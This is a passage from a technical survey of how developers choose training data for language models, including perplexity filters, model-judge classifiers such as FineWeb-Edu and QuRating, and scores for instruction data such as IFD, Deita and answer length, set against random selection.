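Marion and colleagues also tried a scoring model trained on Wikipedia. It worked slightly better than one trained on the crawl, but its best selection was again the middle, at 70% of the data. In CCNet's tests, by contrast, the pages most like Wikipedia had been the best training data. The two studies used different models and measures of success, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A test on unseen crawl text probably favours the middle because it rewards selections that resemble the ordinary crawl.

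Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, therefore judged the trained models by their accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks. For each of two collections, The Pile and Dolma, they trained a 125-million-parameter scoring model on a random part, scored the rest, and trained one-billion-parameter models on half of it. The accuracy scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

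| Training data | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by perplexity | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Middle half | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.6 | 14.5 |

Keeping the high-perplexity half worked best on The Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma. Keeping the low-perplexity half did worse than no selection on both. Ankner and colleagues point out that perplexity has a different meaning here than in CCNet, where the model is trained on Wikipedia and the score measures how closely a text resembles Wikipedia. When the model is trained on the collection itself, perplexity roughly measures how difficult a text is compared with the rest of the collection. Low scores then go to text that is very common in the collection or follows a fixed format.

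The contents of the two collections help explain the different winners. General web pages make up about 16% of The Pile, and the rest comes from curated sources such as scientific papers, legal texts and code. Keeping its high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of two large web subsets and cut the shares of biomedical papers, arXiv papers and GitHub code to a third or less. Since the filter kept half the data overall, it must have kept nearly all the text in those two subsets but at most about a sixth of the papers and code.

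The benchmark results fit this explanation. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the high half improved on general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but its score for symbolic problem solving fell from 4.9 to 2.9. Dolma is already 81% Common Crawl, so adding web pages can improve it less. Its high end may also contain more of the keyword lists and broken text that a crawl collects. Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that predicts the best band for a new collection, so developers would have to find it by experiment.

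Models trained on the selected data were also worse at predicting the original collections. Perplexity on unseen text rose from 7.8 to 8.5 for The Pile and from 13.5 to 14.3 for Dolma. Ankner and colleagues would have rejected both of their best selections if they had judged them by perplexity, as Marion and colleagues did. The classifier experiments showed a similar difference between a model's benchmark accuracy and how well it imitates text.

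It is unclear how much of the benefit carries over to today's far larger models. At three billion parameters, the gain held up on The Pile but shrank from 1.5 points to 0.6 on Dolma. Training the smaller model five times as long also reduced the gain on Dolma, to 0.8 points. Gao also cites the paper on The Pile, in which a perplexity-filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl did worse on certain tasks than the unfiltered crawl.

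### Comparison with other filters

Sachdeva and colleagues made a more recent comparison using C4, a cleaned web corpus of 184 billion tokens. They kept 10% of it by various methods, trained 800-million-parameter models on each selection, and estimated how large a model trained on all of C4 would have to be to perform equally well. The estimate was 713 million parameters for a random 10%, 797 million for the 10% chosen by a quality classifier, and only 301 million for the 10% with the lowest perplexity.

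The test was harsh on narrow or repetitive data because every model trained on 524 billion tokens, going through its selection about 28 times. It also covered only the low end of the perplexity scale, which Marion and Ankner had already found to be the worst part. The result is a strong argument against keeping the most predictable pages, but it leaves the middle band untested.

They also compared how the different scores ranked 500,000 texts, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexities from different sizes of T5 correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.84, but their correlation with the quality classifier was slightly below zero. On this corpus, the two kinds of filter measured almost entirely different things, although developers use both to measure quality.

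Perplexity filtering is still in use, and Sachdeva and colleagues call it arguably one of the most used quality scores for pretraining data. It takes little compute, so it also suits a first pass before a more compute-intensive method. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) describes such a system for choosing which examples people should label. The system selects the examples with the lowest perplexity under a 5-gram model, then uses a second quality score to reconsider those with higher perplexity.

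## Language models as judges of web pages

Resemblance to Wikipedia and low perplexity are indirect signs of quality. Capable language models can assess quality more directly. Developers give a model a page and a plain-language description of what makes a page good, then ask it for a rating. A model used this way is called a model judge.

Running a large model on billions of pages would take too much computing power, so developers usually have the judge rate a sample of a few hundred thousand pages. They then train a small classifier, the student, to predict these ratings, and run the student on the whole crawl. Yandex built its filters this way.

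### FineWeb-Edu

A widely used example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English text from 96 Common Crawl dumps, and then filtered it for educational value. Their judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. It rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding up points under this rubric (shortened here):

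| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Some educational material, but superficial, disorganized or mixed with other things |
| 3 | Coherent, suitable for teaching, and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Highly useful at or below grade-school level, in a clear and consistent style |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching children, easy to follow, with nothing irrelevant or complex |

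Penedo and colleagues set the level at grade school and middle school to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. But the wording for the third point explicitly allows concepts too hard for grade-school pupils, so a technical page can still earn three points.

The student, a linear regression on embeddings from a network with 110 million parameters, was over 600 times smaller than the judge. Penedo and colleagues trained it on 410,000 of the ratings, rounded its output to whole numbers, and kept pages that scored at least 3. They chose this threshold by training models on data filtered at several thresholds and comparing their benchmark scores. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The filter removed about 91% of the tokens and left 1.3 trillion.

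They then trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and the other on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC's school science questions from 46% to 57%.

The gains came with a shift in what the model could imitate. Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of models trained on each dataset on many kinds of text, including these:

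| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| General web pages from Dolma | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

Perplexity on tweets roughly doubled, and rose most on those in AAL. Both Wikipedia rows contain encyclopedia prose, so style is unlikely to explain why one improved and the other got worse. The filter evidently selects by subject as well. Penedo and colleagues also found that pages about education and history made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while pages about business, entertainment and travel made up a smaller share.

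The improvement on scientific papers is odd for a filter meant to find material for children. The lenient criterion for the third point may explain it, since papers and university course notes can pass with a score of 3 even if they could never score 5.

### Two proxies in series

This method puts two proxies in series. The judge's rating stands in for quality, and the student's score stands in for the judge's rating. A page's final score is therefore

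student's score = true quality + judge's error + student's error

Penedo and colleagues tested how well the student copies the judge on 50,000 pages held out of training. They treated Llama's ratings as correct, and the student reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines two rates, the share of pages kept by the student that the judge would also keep and the share of pages the judge would keep that the student also keeps. If both rates were 82%, 18% of the pages the student keeps would be ones the judge would reject. The test includes no human ratings, so it doesn't measure the judge's errors.

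An invented example shows how much such a test can overstate a filter's accuracy. Suppose that true quality varies between pages with a variance of 1, that the judge's error and the student's error in predicting the judge's rating each have a variance of 0.25, and that all three are independent. The student's score then has a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's rating but only 0.82 with true quality. A student that reproduced the judge's ratings exactly would raise the correlation with true quality to 0.89, and only a better judge could raise it further.

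The student mainly learns the judge's consistent errors, such as a preference for a certain tone. Random errors, where the judge rates a page too high or too low for no particular reason, tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of ratings.

### Asking the judge about every page

In Ask-LLM, the method that Sachdeva and colleagues compared with perplexity filtering, the judge scores every page itself, without a student model. It reads the page, followed by a question about whether the page contains useful information for pretraining a language model. The prompt defines a useful page as well formatted, with some knowledge of the world and no harmful, racist or sexist content. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer "yes", and the filter keeps the highest-scoring pages. Sachdeva and colleagues preferred this to asking for a numerical rating because the ratings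 they tried were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included very detailed grading criteria.

Scoring every page is practical only with a fairly small judge. Scoring C4 with one of the researchers' mid-sized judges took about 40% as much computing time as training an 800-million-parameter model, and scoring it with the largest took twice as much as that training run. The researchers point out that many later training runs can reuse the scores.

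In their comparison on 10% of C4, a model trained on pages chosen by a seven-billion-parameter judge performed as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of C4. The model trained on the quality classifier's pages matched one only a little over half that size. However, the classifier's selection did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. All the trained models were T5 models, whose architecture differs from that of most current language models. Google has since used a variant of the method to give low-quality text less weight in the training data of its Gemma 3 models.

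The judges often disagreed about which pages were good. The seven-billion-parameter judge's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with those of two other judges and a slightly negative correlation with those of a third. Yet models trained on the different selections performed similarly. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the selection as a whole, so two judges can disagree on many pages and still choose equally useful sets. If so, a single page's score is weak evidence about that page, even when the filter works overall.

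### Comparing pages in pairs

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made the judge's task easier by having it compare two pages at a time. They first ranked ten documents by writing style themselves. GPT-3.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs when it graded each document from 1 to 10, and 0.79 when it compared the documents in pairs.

They then had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position. To turn comparisons into scores, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that page B beats page A depends only on the difference between their scores:

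P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

A student with 1.3 billion parameters learned to produce scores that fit the judge's choices, and it predicted over 93% of unseen comparisons correctly.

Wettig and colleagues also sampled pages by score instead of keeping only the top of the ranking. The probability of drawing a page with score s was proportional to exp(s/τ), where a lower temperature τ makes the selection stricter. As τ approaches zero, the method selects only the highest-scoring pages, and at a very high τ it selects pages almost regardless of score. They scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so at τ = 2 a page two standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average page.

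They selected 30 billion tokens from a pool of 260 billion and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters. The table compares the two methods by perplexity on unseen text from the pool and average accuracy on ten tasks.

| Criterion | Perplexity, top pages | Perplexity, sampled | Accuracy, top pages | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8% | 46.2% |
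| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9% | 46.0% |

Random selection gave a perplexity of 8.96 and an accuracy of 44.9%. Taking only the top pages made every model much worse at predicting the pool, which Wettig and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of the range of text. Those models also did well on some tasks and badly on others. Sampling removed the increase in perplexity and matched or improved the average accuracy. Sampling by educational value improved results on all ten tasks.

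Selecting pages for writing style barely improved accuracy, even though most people would probably take quality to mean polished prose. Selecting for educational value helped most, but when the researchers read the pages, they found that some had scored high for being about schools or universities, although they taught nothing.

The sampling rule has a precise connection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers use after pretraining to make a model's output score higher on a learned measure of human preference. In RLHF, a penalty on KL divergence keeps the model close to where it started. Suppose we want a distribution p over documents that makes the following as large as possible:

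average score under p − τ · KL(p from the pool)

This expression equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence of p from a distribution proportional to p_pool(x) · exp(s(x)/τ), so it is largest when p equals that distribution. The sampling rule produces the same distribution, apart from small differences because no page is drawn twice. Wettig and colleagues conclude that their method, which trains the model only to predict the next token, approximates pretraining on random text and then using RLHF to steer the model towards documents with higher scores.

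### Several judges and a hundred languages

If each judge has its own consistent errors, developers can try to combine several. To build NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had two other models rate the same 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had used, and trained a student classifier on each set of ratings. They added the DCLM classifier as a third. Each classifier sorted the crawl into 20 equal buckets, and every page received the highest of its three bucket numbers.

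A page therefore reaches the top bucket if any one classifier ranks it in the top 5%. The combined top bucket held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often ranked different pages in their top 5%. This rule keeps good pages that one classifier misses, but it can also admit a page that a single classifier overrates.

To test the resulting order, Su and colleagues trained a partly trained model further on text from each bucket, then grouped the buckets into five levels by benchmark results. Buckets 12 to 17 all fell into one level, so the score probably predicts little about a page's value for training within that range.

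A model of eight billion parameters trained on the high-quality part of the dataset scored 59.0% on MMLU, against 53.4% for DCLM and 42.9% for FineWeb-Edu. The gain can't be credited to the filter alone, because almost half of the high-quality text consisted of questions and answers that another model had generated from the pages. In this test, DCLM, whose classifier measures resemblance to a reference corpus, scored more than ten points higher than FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier was trained on a language model's ratings. A larger version of FineWeb-Edu, with five times as much unique text, did no better, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the difference.

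*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, extends FineWeb-Edu's filter to other languages. A language model translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English, the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the translations, and a new student model learned to predict these scores from the original pages. The scores were already predictions of Llama's ratings, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

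The longer chain still produced a useful filter. Models of one billion parameters trained on the top 10% of pages averaged 41.4% on benchmarks, compared with 38.5% without a quality classifier. On tests of regional and cultural knowledge, they did about as well as models trained with a filter built directly from multilingual examples. The EPFL researchers conclude that their method adds no cultural bias of its own if the English classifier and the embeddings have none. For languages outside the training set, they found mostly positive correlations between the student's scores and those of three other model judges. Those judges used a prompt much like FineWeb-Edu's, so their agreement shows that the scoring criteria carried over, but not that the criteria suit those languages.

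In a related project at the same laboratory, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used reference corpora instead of a judge. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, they trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and used it to filter French web pages. A model trained on the pages this classifier selected had higher average accuracy than one trained on pages selected by a French classifier. The Nordic classifier must therefore detect something that French pages can share with Nordic ones. This could be clear, informative content, but Turki and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or of instructions and answers.

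### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

One way to separate content from presentation is to change only the presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, did this with 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia. They prompted it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two students from Nemotron-CC.

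| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rise from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral as judge | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron as judge | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz put FineWeb-Edu's share at about 7% in their abstract.) These shares are large for filters this strict, given that FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. At a threshold of 4, the rewriting still got about 1% of the pages past the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

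In a second experiment, the researchers sorted FineWeb into 26 subject areas and took 20,000 pages from each. In every area, the rewritten pages had a higher average score than the originals.

The published examples show how much rewriting can change a single page's score. A chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a formal heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user", scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds that to 3, so the review would enter the dataset. A post inviting readers to reply with their own haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, initially 4.17, hardly changed.

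The average rise of 0.3 points on FineWeb-Edu's scale after rewriting might be mostly deserved. The rubric rewards coherence and a clear style, and a capable model's rewrite probably improves both on many pages. Su and colleagues had low-scoring pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and repetition, and they report that this improved the models they trained. The rewriting behind the 0.3-point rise may also have changed the content a little, despite the instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and treat their figures as approximate.

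Clarity doesn't explain the tea review, though, because the original was already easy to follow. Neither version introduces a key concept from a school curriculum, as the third point requires. For pages like this one, the classifier seems to treat an encyclopedic tone as a sign of educational content. Text in that tone often does teach something on the ordinary web, but the association fails once someone can change the tone without changing the content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could exploit this to plant material in training data.

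The experiment doesn't show how common such cases are compared with pages that really improved. To measure that, people would have to rate both versions of a random sample of pages. If Llama also rated both versions, and its ratings stayed the same while the student's rose, the fault would be in the student. Rewriting the pages in another clear style, such as that of a magazine article, would show whether Wikipedia's style in particular matters.

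Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz collected human ratings to find out whether the problem starts with the judge. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. On average, their ratings were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the original judge. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the judge, whose generous ratings the student model then learns.

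That figure is hard to generalize because of how they chose the pages. They started from pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, where a judge is most likely to be wrong. From these, they took equal numbers at each level of Llama's ratings, which gives an average rating of about 2.5. The average classifier score on random pages is only 1.19, so high ratings were heavily overrepresented. An unusually high rating from one rater is often partly due to chance, and other raters tend to rate the same page lower. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if Llama were no more generous than people overall. The paper also doesn't specify whether the students rated the original or rewritten pages.

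## Choosing instruction data by score

After pretraining, a model continues text, which makes it an awkward assistant. If a user types a question, it may respond with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on instruction data, a collection of demonstrations that each pair an instruction with an answer. This stage, known as instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but averages it over the answer alone:

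L(A | Q) = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(aⱼ | Q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Here Q is the instruction, and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer A. The model still learns by imitation, and it mainly picks up the style of the answers, such as their length, tone and layout.

Selection has more influence on instruction data than on web text because instruction datasets are much smaller. A few thousand demonstrations can set how a model answers almost everything, so a trait the filter happens to favor may show up in most of the model's conversations.

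### LIMA and the case for a few good examples

The claim that a small, well-chosen dataset is enough goes back largely to *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

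Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations that Stanford researchers generated with text-davinci-003.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Some of their other results fit this well. For example, adding just 30 dialogues to the training set greatly improved the model's handling of longer conversations.

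The comparison with Alpaca doesn't show that quality made the difference, because the two datasets also differ in author, length and subject. A more direct test used two sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, one filtered and one not. ChatGPT rated models trained on the filtered answers half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. But the filter required a high score from the site's users, a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and no use of "I" or "my". User votes are a plausible sign of quality, while the other rules select a style, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

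### Ratings by a model judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used a model to choose the data, as other developers have done for web pages. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, and a threshold of 4.5 left 9,229 demonstrations, or 18%. The researchers trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on this filtered set and on the full dataset. GPT-4 graded the results and preferred the filtered models' answers on all four sets of test instructions. The filtered models also beat models trained on 9,000 random demonstrations. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

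Accuracy on MMLU, however, fell from 47.9% with the full dataset to 46.1% with the selection, though a random sample of the same size scored only 45.0%. The filter removed 88% of the programming demonstrations, compared with 82% overall, and the smaller model trained on the selection showed no advantage in coding. Chen and colleagues conclude that a selection should keep a balance between subjects, which rating answers one at a time can't ensure.

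Deita, a method from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combines ratings with a check for diversity. Its developers had noticed that ChatGPT gave most demonstrations similar scores when it saw them one at a time. They therefore took 2,000 demonstrations from Alpaca and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together. The researchers repeated the process with the answers, which ChatGPT rewrote to be better. Two student models learned to predict the resulting scores, c for complexity and q for quality, and Deita ranks demonstrations by

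s = q · c

It then works down the ranking and skips any demonstration whose embedding is too similar to one it has already chosen.

Deita selected 6,000 demonstrations from a pool of 300,000. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Training on 6,000 random demonstrations gave 5.84. Training on only 3,000 of Deita's selections roughly matched training on the whole pool, and beyond a certain size, adding more demonstrations from the ranking lowered the score.

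### Instruction-following difficulty

Another score needs no outside judge. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of a demonstration, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced, compares a model's loss on the answer with and without the instruction:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

Suppose the instruction is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the answer is "About ten minutes". A model might assign these invented probabilities:

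| Token | Probability without the instruction | Loss | Probability with the instruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| ten | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| minutes | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 4.14 without the instruction and 1.44 with it, so the IFD is 0.35. The model can already predict most of the answer from the instruction, so training on this demonstration would teach it little. A request for a poem might lower the loss only from 3.0 to 2.7, for an IFD of 0.90. Li, Zhang and colleagues keep the demonstrations with the highest scores because they expect the model to learn the most from them.

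They discard every demonstration that scores above 1, because the instruction then makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies the same cutoff to data for training models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The rule is precarious, though, because the demonstrations it ranks highest score just below the cutoff, and a vague or badly matched answer could easily score 0.98.

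Researchers don't always compute IFD the same way. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines it as a ratio of perplexities, exp(L(A | Q) − L(A)), rather than a ratio of losses, L(A | Q) / L(A). The two definitions can rank the same examples differently. Suppose an instruction cuts the loss on one answer from 0.5 to 0.25 and the loss on another from 4 to 3. The second answer is harder by the ratio of losses (0.75 against 0.50), but the first is harder by the ratio of perplexities (0.78 against 0.37). Two studies could therefore report results for "IFD" after selecting quite different data.

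In the original experiments, the scoring model first trained briefly on 1,000 varied demonstrations so that it could follow instructions. A model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD then beat the official Alpaca model, both with GPT-4 as the grader and in a small human study, where it won 49 of 100 comparisons and lost 26. The margin was much smaller when the same method selected 10% of WizardLM, a dataset with more complex instructions, with 37 wins and 31 losses. In both cases graders preferred the answers but MMLU accuracy fell by about five points, a pattern similar to that of AlpaGasus.

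### Reward-model scores

Developers can also filter with a reward model that they trained for RLHF on pairs of answers, using labels for which answer people preferred. The model, usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula that QuRating used for web pages, assigns a score r(Q, A) to any instruction Q and answer A. Developers rank the demonstrations by r and keep the top ones. This resembles best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) uses such a score, alongside IFD and ratings from GPT-4o, to divide instruction data into high and low quality.

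*Instruction Mining* (2023) gives some idea of whether the score predicts useful data. It reports the average reward, length and perplexity of 129 random subsets of instruction data, and the loss after training on each. In a run of twelve of these subsets, the three with the highest average reward also had the three lowest losses. They had the three lowest perplexities as well, so the reward score may not have added anything beyond perplexity, a simpler measure based on how predictable the text is.

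### Choosing the longest answers

If these scores measure something subtle about quality, they should clearly beat a rule that ignores it. Liu and colleagues made this comparison on two pools, one built from the datasets behind leading open models and a weaker one that included Alpaca. They used each score to select 6,000 demonstrations, and the table gives the MT-Bench grade of the model trained on each selection.

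| Selected by | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answer | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Deita's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| ChatGPT's rating of the answer (from 50,000 examples) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |

In the weaker pool, selecting by answer length worked nearly as well as selecting by the learned quality score. The two may overlap, because the score was built by prompting ChatGPT to add depth and detail at each rewrite, so the student model probably learned to associate quality with length. Selecting by ChatGPT's direct ratings did worse than random selection in both pools. Selecting for high perplexity did worst, and the researchers found that it mostly selected very short answers.

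Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested length more thoroughly in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred it to models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 answers that ChatGPT rated highest, and on LIMA's dataset. It won 46% of comparisons with the LIMA-trained model and lost 28%. Few of the longest answers were also among the top-rated ones, and most had a rating of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. Two nearly unrelated selections therefore both produced models that GPT-4 preferred to one trained on all of Alpaca.

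GPT-4 might simply have been rewarding length, so Zhao and colleagues made the rival models write longer answers. The graders still preferred the model trained on long answers. The researchers also collected 425 judgements from people told to disregard length, and the same model won 71% of them. The human comparison was only with a model trained on the full Alpaca dataset, so it doesn't show that people prefer the long-answer model to one trained on ChatGPT's selection.

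Their results on AlpacaEval 2.0 are also closer than their abstract suggests. This benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong reference model. Training on the longest answers gave a win rate of 3.2%, and training on the top-rated ones gave 2.7%, a difference of about four prompts. ChatGPT's ratings came out slightly ahead on a second dataset, and LIMA came out slightly ahead with a larger base model. It is safer to conclude that length is about as good as a judge's rating than that it is better.

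### Comparisons with random selection

Most of these experiments select around 10,000 demonstrations or fewer from a modest pool. Developers of widely used models train on far more. Alibaba, for example, used over 500,000 for Qwen2, according to Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. They tested scores that need no outside judge on two large collections, one of them OpenHermes 2.5, which DCLM's developers used as a standard for good web text. Hardly any of the scores beat random selection by a significant margin. Selecting by length was the most dependable method, particularly for weaker base models.

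Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, compared four ways of selecting data (AlpaGasus, IFD, Deita and choosing the longest answers) with random sampling on four datasets. With GPT-4 as the grader, only Deita consistently beat random sampling. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 demonstrations written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. They graded each model on only 300 prompts, which leaves a sampling error of about three percentage points, so some such reversals may be due to chance. Scoring Dolly by IFD also cost about $32 in computing, six times the cost of training on the whole dataset.

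The largest test comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They rebuilt the pool of 5.8 million demonstrations behind TÜLU 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then made several selections of 326,000 demonstrations, the size of TÜLU 2's own training set, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on each. They averaged each model's results over six tests, including SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, and AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 grades.

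| Selection | MMLU | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced between sources | 51.5 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 53.1 | 86.2 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 49.1 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 45.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| TÜLU 2's own mixture | 50.0 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

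Drawing evenly from the pool's sources raised the average by three points without scoring any demonstrations. IFD had the lowest average but the best AlpacaEval result in the table. Most of its deficit comes from a very low score on SQuAD. Without that test, IFD would average 38.9 and balanced random selection 40.8. A model trained on long, conversational answers may well find the right phrase in a passage but include it in a full paragraph, which SQuAD marks as wrong.

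Ivison and colleagues attribute IFD's good AlpacaEval result to a bias towards certain sources, since training on text from GPT models raises scores on this benchmark. So the IFD score may mainly have selected a style of answering that happened to suit the benchmark's grader.

RDS+ was the best method, but unlike the others, it used sample questions from the benchmarks. It selects demonstrations that resemble those questions, as measured by the model's internal representations. When the researchers instead used prompts from Arena Hard, a separate benchmark, RDS+ still averaged 50.4. But on the pool of TÜLU 3, the successor model, the Arena Hard version averaged 67.3, compared with 74.7 for random selection. The official mixture of 939,000 demonstrations averaged 73.3, slightly less than a random selection of the same size. None of these tests included ratings by a model judge or a reward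 model, so they don't show how well those ratings would work at this scale.

In most results from 2026, choosing data by score did little or no better than choosing it at random. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty scores with random choice, which was consistently competitive and often best. Training on half of each dataset worked about as well as training on all of it, which suggests that the data was so repetitive that almost any half would do. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and predicted in advance that training on the top quarter would beat training on a random quarter by more than two points. The top quarter averaged 69.5 and the random quarter 69.0.

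A few recent papers do report gains. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) claims a relative improvement of 2% to 3% over the best competing method when selecting 10,000 demonstrations for one model, and somewhat less for another. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of methods that select for a known task, such as RDS+, shrinks as the selection grows. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes combining several scores. In its experiments, the best single score changed with the task and the size of the model, and random selection was the strongest alternative to the new method on reasoning tests with the smallest model.

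### When similar models select and grade

Three OpenAI models had a part in the AlpaGasus result. Text-davinci-003 wrote the answers, ChatGPT selected them, and GPT-4 graded the trained model. Deita likewise used ChatGPT to rewrite and rank its examples, and GPT-4 to grade the outcome. If the selecting and grading models share a taste that has nothing to do with quality, the experiment measures

improvement in grade = improvement in quality + improvement in fit to the shared taste

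and the grade alone can't tell the two apart.

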